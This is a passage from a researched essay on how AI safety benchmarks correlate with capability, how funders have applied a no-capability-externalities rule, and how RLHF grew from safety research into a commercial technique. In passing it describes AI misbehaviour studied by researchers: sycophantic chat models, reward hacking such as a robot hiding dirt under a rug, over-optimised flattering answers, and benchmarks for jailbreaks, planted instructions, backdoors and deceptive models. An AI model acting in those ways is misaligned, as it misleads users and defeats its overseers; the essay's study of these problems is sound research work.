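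Benchmarks in the same area often differ in how their scores relate to capability. For example, the more capable chat models were better at recognising moral considerations but also more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of ethical knowledge tend to rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

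The two halves of BBQ differ for a simpler reason. An ambiguous question might mention a man and a woman who go to the gym and ask which of them is strong, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated version adds the missing information, so it mainly tests reading comprehension. Google DeepMind reported performance on the disambiguated questions as a safety result.

The explanation for calibration is mathematical. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a "refinement" term. For a model that is right with probability *p*, refinement equals *p*(1 − *p*). It accounts for the whole difference between the two perfectly calibrated models described earlier, and across models with very different accuracies its effect is much larger than that of the calibration error. RMS calibration error leaves refinement out, but it is still less cleanly separated from accuracy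 than the headline correlation of 20.1% suggests. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the chat models' correlation was 47.9%, above the study's cutoff for "low".

Adversarial robustness measures split the same way for vision models as for language models. Performance on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Robustness to an attack that searches for a damaging change to each image had a correlation of −41.8%. Older adversarial benchmarks are fixed lists of hard examples, and models seem to have gotten better at them by improving generally.

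Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to what overlaps with capability. They list plausible arguments for and against working on each area and show that the data sometimes support one side and sometimes the other. Adversarial robustness is good evidence for their conclusion, because Hendrycks and Woodside treated it as one area in 2022 and it turned out to contain benchmarks of opposite kinds. But the 2022 arguments about human preferences and the Brier score were also verbal, and they held up. The study did not test how often such arguments succeed, which would have required people to predict the correlations in advance.

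### From benchmarks to research projects

The 2022 test measures how a method changes a model, while the capabilities correlation compares existing models with one another. Suppose a team gets a model to admit uncertainty instead of repeating a popular myth, without teaching it any new facts. Its TruthfulQA score rises and its capabilities score stays the same, so the project easily passes the test, even though TruthfulQA has a capabilities correlation of 81.2%. Another team might reduce a model's bias with better training data that also improves its reasoning, and the team could not have predicted that improvement from the low correlations of the bias benchmarks.

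Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, since accuracy then stays roughly fixed. But they object that researchers do not keep to such rules. Early work on image classifiers' robustness to blur and noise used a metric that corrected for general accuracy, and later papers gradually moved away from it. They would therefore build the correction into the benchmark.

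They also say that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas, had a correlation of 25.8% among base models, but most models scored around 100% on it, so their ranking carries little information.

The meaning of a high correlation is more contentious. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the study, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) argued that problems which shrink as models grow can be left to capabilities researchers. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that general methods that use growing computing power tend to overtake more specialised ones. By this reasoning, safety researchers should look for problems that scale won't solve.

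This is sensible advice about where extra effort is likely to matter, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether a model is safe *enough*. If each new model is slightly more truthful than the last, the correlation will be 100% even if the best one still states a falsehood in one of every ten answers. Researchers may need to fix that problem sooner than scaling would.

GPQA may also be a poor measure of progress on scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems on work they cannot check themselves. Researchers use the benchmark for experiments in which non-experts try to get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. The 77.7% correlation shows that more capable models answer more of the questions correctly, but not whether a given oversight method helps the non-expert. Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations do not isolate any such safety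 benefit, which is a fair criticism of the evaluations. In a footnote to the post, adamk and colleagues concede that a high correlation may only mean that a benchmark does not measure the property of concern.

They also hope to increase some correlations. If someone found a training technique that made robustness grow automatically with capability, researchers could work on other problems. A high correlation would therefore be a success for a training technique, even though it is a defect in a benchmark meant to measure differential progress.

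A strong negative correlation with capability, such as WMDP's −87.5%, is as close a relationship as a positive correlation of the same size. Ren and colleagues describe WMDP as not prone to safetywashing because a more capable model gets a worse score, but this also means a model can do well by knowing very little. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the related point that people may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because GPT-5 could help design weapons and GPT-2 could not. Such a benchmark is useful for checking whether a method removes dangerous knowledge from a given model, but much less useful for comparing the safety efforts behind a weak model and a strong one.

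Finally, the study leaves out transparency and anomaly detection because they had no well-established benchmarks. Both were on the 2022 list of areas where Hendrycks and Woodside expected few capability externalities, and the capabilities correlation cannot be used to test that expectation.

### Which models are in the sample

Suppose we add a sixth model to the five invented ones. It has the highest capabilities score and the lowest safety score, perhaps because its developer skipped safety training. The sum of squared rank differences rises to 34 and the correlation falls from 80% to 3%, even though the benchmark's questions haven't changed.

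Something like this happens in the real data. Switching from base to chat models changes the sign of the correlation for BBQ Ambiguous (from 30.8% to −37.3%) and for CrowS-Pairs (from −31.6% to 28.5%). The correlation for human jailbreaks shrinks from −79.2% to −31.4%. Base models have had no training to refuse harmful requests, so the more capable ones are presumably better at producing what the attacker wants. Ren and colleagues say the analysis generally does not change markedly between base and chat models. This is true of most of the high correlations but less true of the low ones.

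A reader of the forum post objected that the method describes the history of AI progress more than it describes benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have put more safety work into them. If so, safety would rise with capability in the data even if capability did not cause the increase. A co-author replied that the method makes most sense within one class of models, or even one family, and that future safety training should try to tie more safety properties to capability. This only partly answers the objection, because models of one family usually differ less in their safety training, but there are also fewer to compare.

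The correlations can also change over time. According to adamk and colleagues, TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale when models were weaker, and they thought it reasonable to expect sycophancy to become more correlated too. This is in tension with the advice to work on whatever is uncorrelated today. They answer that the current correlation is a starting point for judging which problems will persist.

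Commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, nostalgebraist raised a different problem. A diagram in the study treats a benchmark as liable to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation and a high "slope", but the methods section never defines slope. If the five invented safety scores all lay between 60.0 and 60.4 in the same order, the correlation would still be 80%, but the difference would be too small for any developer to advertise as a breakthrough. nostalgebraist suggested reporting how much the scores vary across models, or using the slope alone, since the worry is about benchmarks that rise *a lot* with capability. One of the post's authors agreed that variation would be a more natural description and said they had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark.

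### Measurements from 2026

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but the largest later study broadly supports its main finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 open and closed models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks whose scores barely separated the models or depended on answer formatting, then sorted the rest by what each was supposed to measure. Scores on benchmarks for the same thing should agree more with one another than with scores on other benchmarks.

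Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse. The results held when Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, which suggests that the overlap is not limited to the generation of models that Ren and colleagues tested.

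Bias benchmarks look more prone to safetywashing than they did in 2024, when Ren and colleagues concluded that the ones they tested were generally not prone to it, apart from a few such as BBQ Disambiguated. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's overall accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 23). They note that this score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

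They also found that scoring format, which the 2024 study had not examined, may cause correlation. Benchmarks with the same format tended to agree, and format predicted agreement better than subject matter did. The effect was strongest for benchmarks where a language model grades free-form answers. Most of the twelve capability benchmarks in the 2024 study use multiple-choice questions, as do several of the safety benchmarks with high correlations, including TruthfulQA and GPQA. The jailbreak tests require free-form answers, so format may account for some of the difference between their correlations and those of the multiple-choice safety benchmarks. Format can't explain all of the difference, because WMDP is also multiple-choice and its strong correlation has a straightforward explanation.

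Refusal is more clearly a separate property. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and Desai and colleagues found that no single underlying trait explained both results well. They add that low agreement between safety benchmarks does not prove the benchmarks are badly designed, since a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. Their analysis does not remove the effect of general ability, which influences almost every benchmark, and they leave that step for future work.

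*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to distrust a single correlation. The researchers tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, although researchers had once used GPQA to study oversight.

One of their benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its official score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often the records it flags are in fact unsafe. This score correlated with MMLU at 76%. The share of harmless records that the model correctly called harmless correlated with MMLU at only 16%, although both measures come from the same answers. The official score also has a basic flaw, because a program that always answers "unsafe" gets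 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

The 16% figure came from 20 models. Among the first nine, the correlation was 85%. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, was −64% among seven models, suggesting a trade-off, but 2% among 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50% or at most −50%. The 2024 study had more models than that, so chance is a much less likely explanation for its correlations near 80% than for those around 30% or 40%.

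Wang and colleagues also removed the part of each ranking that their capability measure predicts. This comes closer to the 2022 idea of comparing a safety score with what an ordinary model of the same capability would get. After the adjustment, AgentHarm still correlated at 72% with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so they seem to share something beyond general knowledge. But the result is based on 19 models, and its interval runs from 17% to 97%.

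## Who has used the criterion to choose or fund research?

At least two programmes have made a version of the criterion a condition for receiving money. One was a US government grant programme in 2023, and the other was a prize competition that the Center for AI Safety opened in 2024. Neither set a numerical test, and neither required that the work add no capabilities.

### The National Science Foundation's scope rule

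The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a government agency that funds academic research. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for making systems with machine learning components safe, in areas such as medicine, criminal justice and finance. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, in partnership with two philanthropic funders, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

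The call excluded any project that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance metrics unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. A team that planned to improve anomaly detection just by training a more accurate classifier would therefore have been ineligible, but a team with a new detection method that also made the classifier more accurate could still apply. Like question 14 of the x-risk sheet, the rule covers safety gains that come from capability gains. It does not cover capability gains that come from safety work, so it is more a rule against safetywashing than against capability externalities.

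The rest of the call supports this reading. Applicants had to define the safety property precisely, list the conditions under which it would hold, and plan how to test it. Reviewers also considered the project's scientific merit and its benefits to society, which the agency says can include greater US economic competitiveness. None of the review criteria required reviewers to count a capability gain against a proposal. The call's list of things that safety may require includes ways to improve a system's performance by adapting its internal logic.

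The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Adversarial robustness in image models was one of the areas with the best evidence that researchers could make progress without adding capability, so the call ruled out some of the work that best meets the 2022 test.

ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that 11 projects received a total of $10.9 million. One of them was to build on distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the whole range of rewards an action might bring rather than only the average, which can help it avoid rare disasters. Researchers had also used the technique to get higher scores in Atari games, one of the measures of general capability that Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested. The project may well have been a good one, and it followed the rule as long as its safety gains did not come mainly from better ordinary performance.

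Outsiders cannot check whether anyone lost a grant under the rule, because NSF treats its reviews as confidential and sends them only to the applicant, though its philanthropic partners could see them without the reviewers' names. The rule may have had more effect on researchers who read the call and decided not to apply, but there would be no record of them.

### Prizes from the Center for AI Safety

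In 2022 the Center for AI Safety applied its director's test mostly indirectly, through the topics it suggested. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the announcement of a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that explained well how their work related to existential risk. It set no condition about capabilities. The Center's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered up to $500,000 that year, also without such a condition, but it referred applicants to the list of open problems that Hendrycks and Woodside had chosen with capability externalities in mind. The organisers cancelled that competition after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose money funded it.

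A research contest may not need a separate rule against raising general capabilities if its task is unlikely to raise them. For example, the ML Safety Newsletter advertised a 2022 contest to detect Trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model suddenly change its behaviour. A better detector does not change the model, so contestants were unlikely to raise its general capabilities.

An explicit rule came with SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks with $250,000 in prizes from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. The Center for AI Safety announced that "benchmarks must clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that the competition would encourage progress in safety without also encouraging general advances in capabilities. Nearly a hundred teams entered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, these were the winners:

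| Benchmark | Prize | Contents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | 40 professional-level hacking exercises | Hacking ability |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | 97 tasks and over 600 security tests for agents that handle untrusted data | Usefulness, and resistance to planted instructions |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Several kinds of attack that plant hidden triggers in a model | Vulnerability to those attacks |
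| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | 40 critical security flaws in real web applications | Ability to exploit them |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | 20,000 text prompts and 8,000 images | Resistance to attempts to bypass refusals |
| Poser | $20,000 | 324 pairs of models, each with one aligned and one deceptive member | How well a method detects deception from a model's internals |
| SAD | $20,000 | Over 13,000 questions | What a model knows about itself and its situation |
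| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Biology lab protocols with errors | Ability to find and correct the errors |

Four of the eight (Cybench, CVE-Bench, SAD and BioLP-bench) measure capabilities. Whether they satisfy the rule depends on what "delineate" means. They pass if a benchmark only has to make clear whether it measures safety or capabilities, since tasks such as hacking are clearly tests of capability. They look more doubtful if the benchmark must also avoid giving developers a capability to aim for. A company could train its models to score higher on Cybench, and a model that can correct lab protocols, as BioLP-bench requires, would be useful for legitimate biology research.

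There are good safety reasons to measure dangerous abilities. Open Philanthropy's call for research on capability evaluations pointed to "if-then commitments", under which a developer agrees to take a precaution if its system reaches a certain level of capability. Such a commitment is of little use if nobody can tell when the system has reached that level. Measuring an ability also doesn't increase it, so this work can pass the capability-externality test, at least until someone uses the benchmark for training.

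The judges considered how clearly each SafeBench entry assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. Ren and colleagues published the capabilities correlation while the competition was still open, but the Center for AI Safety did not list a limit on it among the judges' considerations. The newsletter describes only the winners and not the roughly ninety other entries, so we cannot tell whether the rule excluded any benchmark that would otherwise have won. But the list of winners suggests that the judges did not apply the rule strictly.

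### Cooperation without better deception

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that started with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, applies differential progress to a narrower field by supporting research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and with one another. Some of the skills involved can also be used to harm others. For example, an agent that understands what someone else wants can use that knowledge to find a fair compromise or to deceive them more effectively, and an agent that can bind itself to promises can do the same with threats.

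The foundation wants significant progress on cooperative capabilities relative to dual-use ones. It defines cooperative capabilities as those that increase social welfare in a wide range of environments. This principle resembles the standard of improving the safety-capabilities balance, but it compares two kinds of social skill and does not directly include general capability. A project that made agents better at reasoning could satisfy the principle if it helped them cooperate much more than it helped them manipulate.

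The Cooperative AI Foundation explained in *Research Grants 2025* that it would be unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, because such research can usually attract other money. This policy may exclude many of the same projects as a rule against capability externalities, but it does little to slow capabilities, because other funders are most likely to support the projects it rejects.

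The principle is difficult to apply when the research is meant to produce cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, drew partly on a proposal from the British research agency ARIA for infrastructure that would let AI agents make secure contracts with each other on a large scale. Reliable contracts could prevent conflicts between agents, but they would also let companies give agents far more work.

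### Research that rival states could share

Governments face a version of the same problem when they consider joint research with a rival. The United States and China might each want the other's AI systems to become safer but not more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) assesses four areas of technical safety research against four risks of cooperation. Joint research can advance the rival's capabilities, but research that adds no capability can also be unsuitable because it reveals secrets. For example, tests of whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive national security information.

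Their work influenced a broader statement of research priorities. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarises the views of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from American AI companies and Chinese universities. It covers only research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Like "primarily" in the American grant rule, "merely" leaves room for research that does both.

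Within that scope, Song and colleagues identify "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would want to share widely for their own benefit. Drawing on Bucknall and co-authors, they name three candidates:

- certain verification mechanisms, which can help one party check another's claims about its AI;
- standards for managing risk;
- risk evaluations.

They add carefully defined risk thresholds, the levels of measured danger at which a developer must act. They cite Boeing and Airbus as a comparison, since the two companies compete for customers but share information about aviation safety.

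Evaluations appear here as a good subject for cooperation, although weapons tests were the example of a risky subject. Both judgements can hold if rivals share general methods, such as how to make a test repeatable, and keep the dangerous questions to themselves. Whole research areas may therefore be too broad a category for deciding what to share.

Song and colleagues describe the advances that are easiest to share as those with "minimal competitive edge", which is also a different condition from minimal capability externality. Suppose two countries share a training method that improves both countries' models equally. Neither gains a competitive edge, but dangerous AI may arrive sooner for everyone. A cheaper way to certify medical software, on the other hand, could give a company a large advantage over its rivals without making any model more intelligent. Rivals who care only about their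 relative position would share the training method and keep the certification method secret. Under the capability-externality test, they would do the opposite.

### A fund with a measured threshold

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, goes further than any of these funders by proposing a fund that would measure the capabilities correlation of every project before paying for it. The fund exists only as a mathematical model. "Pigouvian" in the title refers to a tax that charges people for the harm their activity does to others, as a carbon tax does.

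The "matchmaker" would help competing AI companies share computing power, data and research findings. Companies would pay it a fee because such deals are difficult to arrange directly. Sharing would make their AI more valuable and bring its release closer, which would leave less time for safety research. The fee is supposed to equal the expected damage from this acceleration, and the matchmaker would spend it on alignment research.

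The model's account of the race comes from a 2025 paper by Tan. Let *V* be the value of a safe system, *I* the cost of developing it, *D* the damage from an unsafe one, and *π* the probability that a system released now is safe. The first company to release gets a share 1 − *S* of the value and the second gets *S*, which is less than half. A company does better by releasing first than second once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*). *D* is not in this formula because both companies suffer the damage whichever of them goes first. But releasing the system is worthwhile on balance only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*).

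If *I* is 1, *D* is 100, *S* is a quarter and *π* is 90%, the first threshold is about 2.2 and the second about 16.3. At any value between them, competition pushes a company to release a system even though the company expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "Suicide Region". With these numbers, the range disappears only when the probability of safety reaches 99.5%.

The fund has to raise safety to that level before the leading company's system becomes valuable enough to release. Some of the research it pays for will speed up capabilities instead, and Kapelko calls this share *ρ*. The result depends on five other quantities:

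- *α* is how much each unit of money speeds up safety research.
- *κ* is how much each unit of leaked money speeds up capabilities.
- *τ* is the time spent on safety research before release.
- *Γ* measures how far the leading company is from release, on a logarithmic scale.
- *L* is the amount of safety progress needed to close the region.

The critical share is then

ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + Lκ)

If *ρ* is below this threshold, a large enough fund will succeed before the deadline. If *ρ* is at or above it, no amount of money is enough, because each extra dollar brings the deadline forward at least as fast as it advances safety. For example, if *τΓα* is 3 and *Lκ* is 1, the threshold is 0.75. A fund with *ρ* at 0.5 then needs three times as much money as one with no leakage, and a fund with *ρ* at 0.7 needs fifteen times as much. The matchmaker would choose a cutoff safely below the threshold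 and reject every project whose measured correlation was above that cutoff.

The weakest assumption is that *ρ* can be both the share of money that leaks into capabilities and the capabilities correlation of Ren and colleagues. Their correlation describes a benchmark, not a research project, and a correlation of 50% does not mean that half the money went to capabilities. The fund might therefore reject a project with no leakage just because the researchers reported their results on TruthfulQA, which has a high correlation. Kapelko also suggests taking *κ* from the 2024 study's figures on interpretability research, but that study left interpretability out and did not measure capability gains per dollar in any area.

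The threshold also depends on a simplified formula that treats the current pace of safety research as if it had always applied. Kapelko shows that in the stricter version, a fund with any leakage eventually does worse as it grows, because the leaked money speeds up the race faster than safety can accumulate. Staying below the threshold therefore does not guarantee success, and the fund must also avoid growing too large.

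The calculation also leaves out the matchmaker's own effect on the race. In the model, a deal between two equally valuable companies multiplies the value of both by the same factor, which must bring release closer. The fee is meant to compensate for this, but the comparison of times used to derive ρ_crit counts only the leaked research money. Including the deals would lower the threshold, and if they sped up the race enough, even a fund with no leakage could fail.

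The model also needs a steady supply of deals, and companies that do not bypass the matchmaker once they have met. Kapelko accepts that national AI programmes might stay out and that some safety research will always leak. In response, Kapelko compares the fund with present practice, in which foundations, governments and companies pay for alignment research without a common filter based on the correlation, and argues that a fund with poor measurements would at worst choose projects about as well as existing funders do. Even if that is right about the choice of projects, the fund would raise its money by helping AI companies move faster, which existing funders do not do.

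## How did learning from human feedback become a commercial technique?

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which they considered a contribution to AI safety. By early 2022 OpenAI was using a later version of the method to train the language models it sold, and at the end of that year it released ChatGPT. The safety researchers thought that a good safety method should be useful, and some of them turned this one into a product themselves.

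### The cost of human judgement

Paul Christiano, who led much of this work, wrote his first post on the subject in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI safe was to have people judge a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train the system to act in ways they judged well. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, since people can misjudge consequences and a system might behave well until it was able to do serious damage. Few of his colleagues were interested in those problems, because most thought training on human judgements would be too expensive to work.

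Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on the cost of human feedback, considers a system that answers questions. The usual method was to train such a system to imitate answers written by people. This gives no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one, and it discourages the system from admitting ignorance or outdoing the people it imitates. People could instead rate the system's own answers, but they would have to keep rating as the answers changed. The essay therefore proposes training a second model, an evaluator, to predict the ratings and using its predictions to train the first. It also suggests that comparing answers may work better than scoring them, because raters would have to keep adjusting their scores as the system improved.

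That is already the outline of RLHF. The essay argued for it on safety grounds. Cheaper feedback would help the approaches that involve people most compete with other approaches, and it would let researchers start experimenting with them.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) brought the same difficulty to a wider audience of machine learning researchers. It described five research problems connected with accidents, including one it called scalable oversight. Ideally, an office-cleaning robot would learn to do what its user would approve of after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can inspect it that long after every training attempt. The developers have to use signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy that one by hiding the mess under a rug. One proposed solution was to show the robot its true reward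 on a small fraction of attempts and train a model to predict the reward on the others.

Amodei and colleagues added that an effective method of this kind would probably be "useful for reinforcement learning, independent of its relevance to safety". They foresaw a capability externality six years before Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a test for one, and they mentioned it as an advantage. The six authors included Christiano; Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic; and John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI later built ChatGPT.

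### Backflips and Atari games

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a high reward, normally calculated by a formula that a programmer wrote. Researchers had been replacing the formula with human ratings or rankings for years when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in 2017. They followed the basic approach of research from 2012 and 2014, but made it work with deep neural networks, on much harder tasks, and with a practical amount of human time.

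Christiano had considered using simulated feedback for the whole project, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the clip they preferred. They could also mark the two as equally good or impossible to compare. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on the predicted reward while the contractors compared new clips.

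| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robotics (eight tasks) | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Atari games (seven) | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but often worse than training on the true score |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Learned to flip, land upright and repeat |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
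| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Kept level for much of the time, but changes of background confused the agent |

A typical comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, so the robotics and Atari experiments with human feedback each needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The agents received feedback on less than 1% of what they did. In the ordinary version of the Atari game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than a standard algorithm with access to the true score, because people gave the agent credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

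The last three tasks had no ready-made reward formula. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the researchers spent two hours writing a formula for backflips by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant than the one learned from human feedback. OpenAI presented the project as its safety team's work and used the announcement to recruit for that team. The experiment served both of the motives that Christiano and colleagues gave: extending reinforcement learning to tasks whose goals are hard to specify, and reducing the risk of systems pursuing a formula that did not match what people wanted.

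### How the method works

For language models, developers start with a pretrained model and usually fine-tune it on answers written by people. They then take three steps.

First, the model produces several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.

Second, the developers fit a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns one number, *r*. They assume that these numbers determine how likely a person is to prefer answer A to answer B, using a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

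P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 73%. If A scores 4 instead, the chance is 95%. The reward model's error on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the error is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the total error over all comparisons is as low as possible.

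Only the difference between two scores matters, so the developers can set the zero point anywhere. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that a person chose at random. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

Third, the developers train the language model to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, training maximises the average of

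*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

Here π is the probability the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model gives 3 points to a flattering answer and 2 to a plain one, and training has raised the probability of the flattering answer from 1% to 20% while leaving that of the plain one unchanged. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.2 the flattering answer scores 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, still more than the plain answer's 2. With β at 0.5 it scores 1.5, which is less than the plain answer.

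The penalty is necessary because the reward model is an approximation, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those people compared. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models with progressively weaker penalties and asked people to judge the results. A little training improved the summaries, but with more training people liked them less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

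### From robots to summaries

Christiano never thought RLHF was a complete solution, and he was more interested in two methods for supervising systems on work that people cannot judge unaided. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from AI systems that handle parts of it, and a model then learns from the combined result. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Both methods involve learning from expensive human judgements, so researchers had to get RLHF, the basic version, working first. Christiano also thought warnings about how RLHF would eventually fail would convince few people until someone had built it.

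He planned to have a version for language models by the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. A trial in mid-2017, with the weaker language models then available, did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around that time and wanted to move on to debate, started a larger team in 2018. That same year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* set out a research direction for making agents behave as their users intend by learning a reward function from feedback.

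*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reported the first results from OpenAI's language work. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style from only 5,000 human choices, each between four continuations. People then preferred its text to the original model's in 86% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the style.

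The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the models had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the text and skip irrelevant openings. The raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, though not to the first three sentences of the article, possibly because copying is a quick sign that a summary is accurate. Ziegler and colleagues had bought the ratings from Scale AI, a data-labelling company. When picking the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with Scale's workers only 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

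Stiennon and colleagues fixed this mainly by training the raters, answering their questions in a shared chat room and checking their agreement throughout. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons between two summaries, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained using a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, produced summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. The larger of their two feedback models, with 6.7 billion parameters, also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news, although it had learned to summarise only from Reddit posts.

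The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage, but most of it remained after a correction for length. A bigger gap in the evidence is that Stiennon and colleagues did not show that comparisons were the best use of the money. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of human labour. The team could not afford to spend the same effort on writing excellent example summaries for comparison.

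They mainly wanted to make machine learning systems do what their designers want, both in existing applications such as video recommendations and in more capable future systems, whose mistakes would be more serious and harder to spot. They were particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily judge the output. They also listed more immediate uses, including dialogue, translation and question answering. Christiano, who led the team by then, considered the result nearly ready for production. Some team members started applying it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe eventually led this effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left in early 2021 to return to theoretical work. Filan (2021), who interviewed him that year, introduced him as the former head of OpenAI's language-model alignment team.

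Amplification and debate took longer than Christiano had hoped. He later wrote that he had expected them to give interesting results with language models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Learning from human feedback, the first step of the safety programme, was therefore ready to sell years before amplification and debate, the second step, worked.

### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

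OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Like any purely pretrained model, it continued the text it was given and did not reliably follow instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story.

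OpenAI's alignment team ran the project, but most of the requests in the training data came from customers, who had typed them into OpenAI's website for trying out its models. About 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI, wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers four to nine at a time, so one ranking gave up to 36 comparisons between pairs of answers. The datasets were small by the standards of pretraining, with 13,000 requests used for the example answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

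People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was also given a few examples of instructions and answers, so some of the advantage arose because GPT-3 had not been shown what kind of answer was expected. The small InstructGPT model was better at the tasks that OpenAI's customers brought, about 57% of which were open-ended writing and brainstorming, though it did not contain more knowledge than GPT-3.

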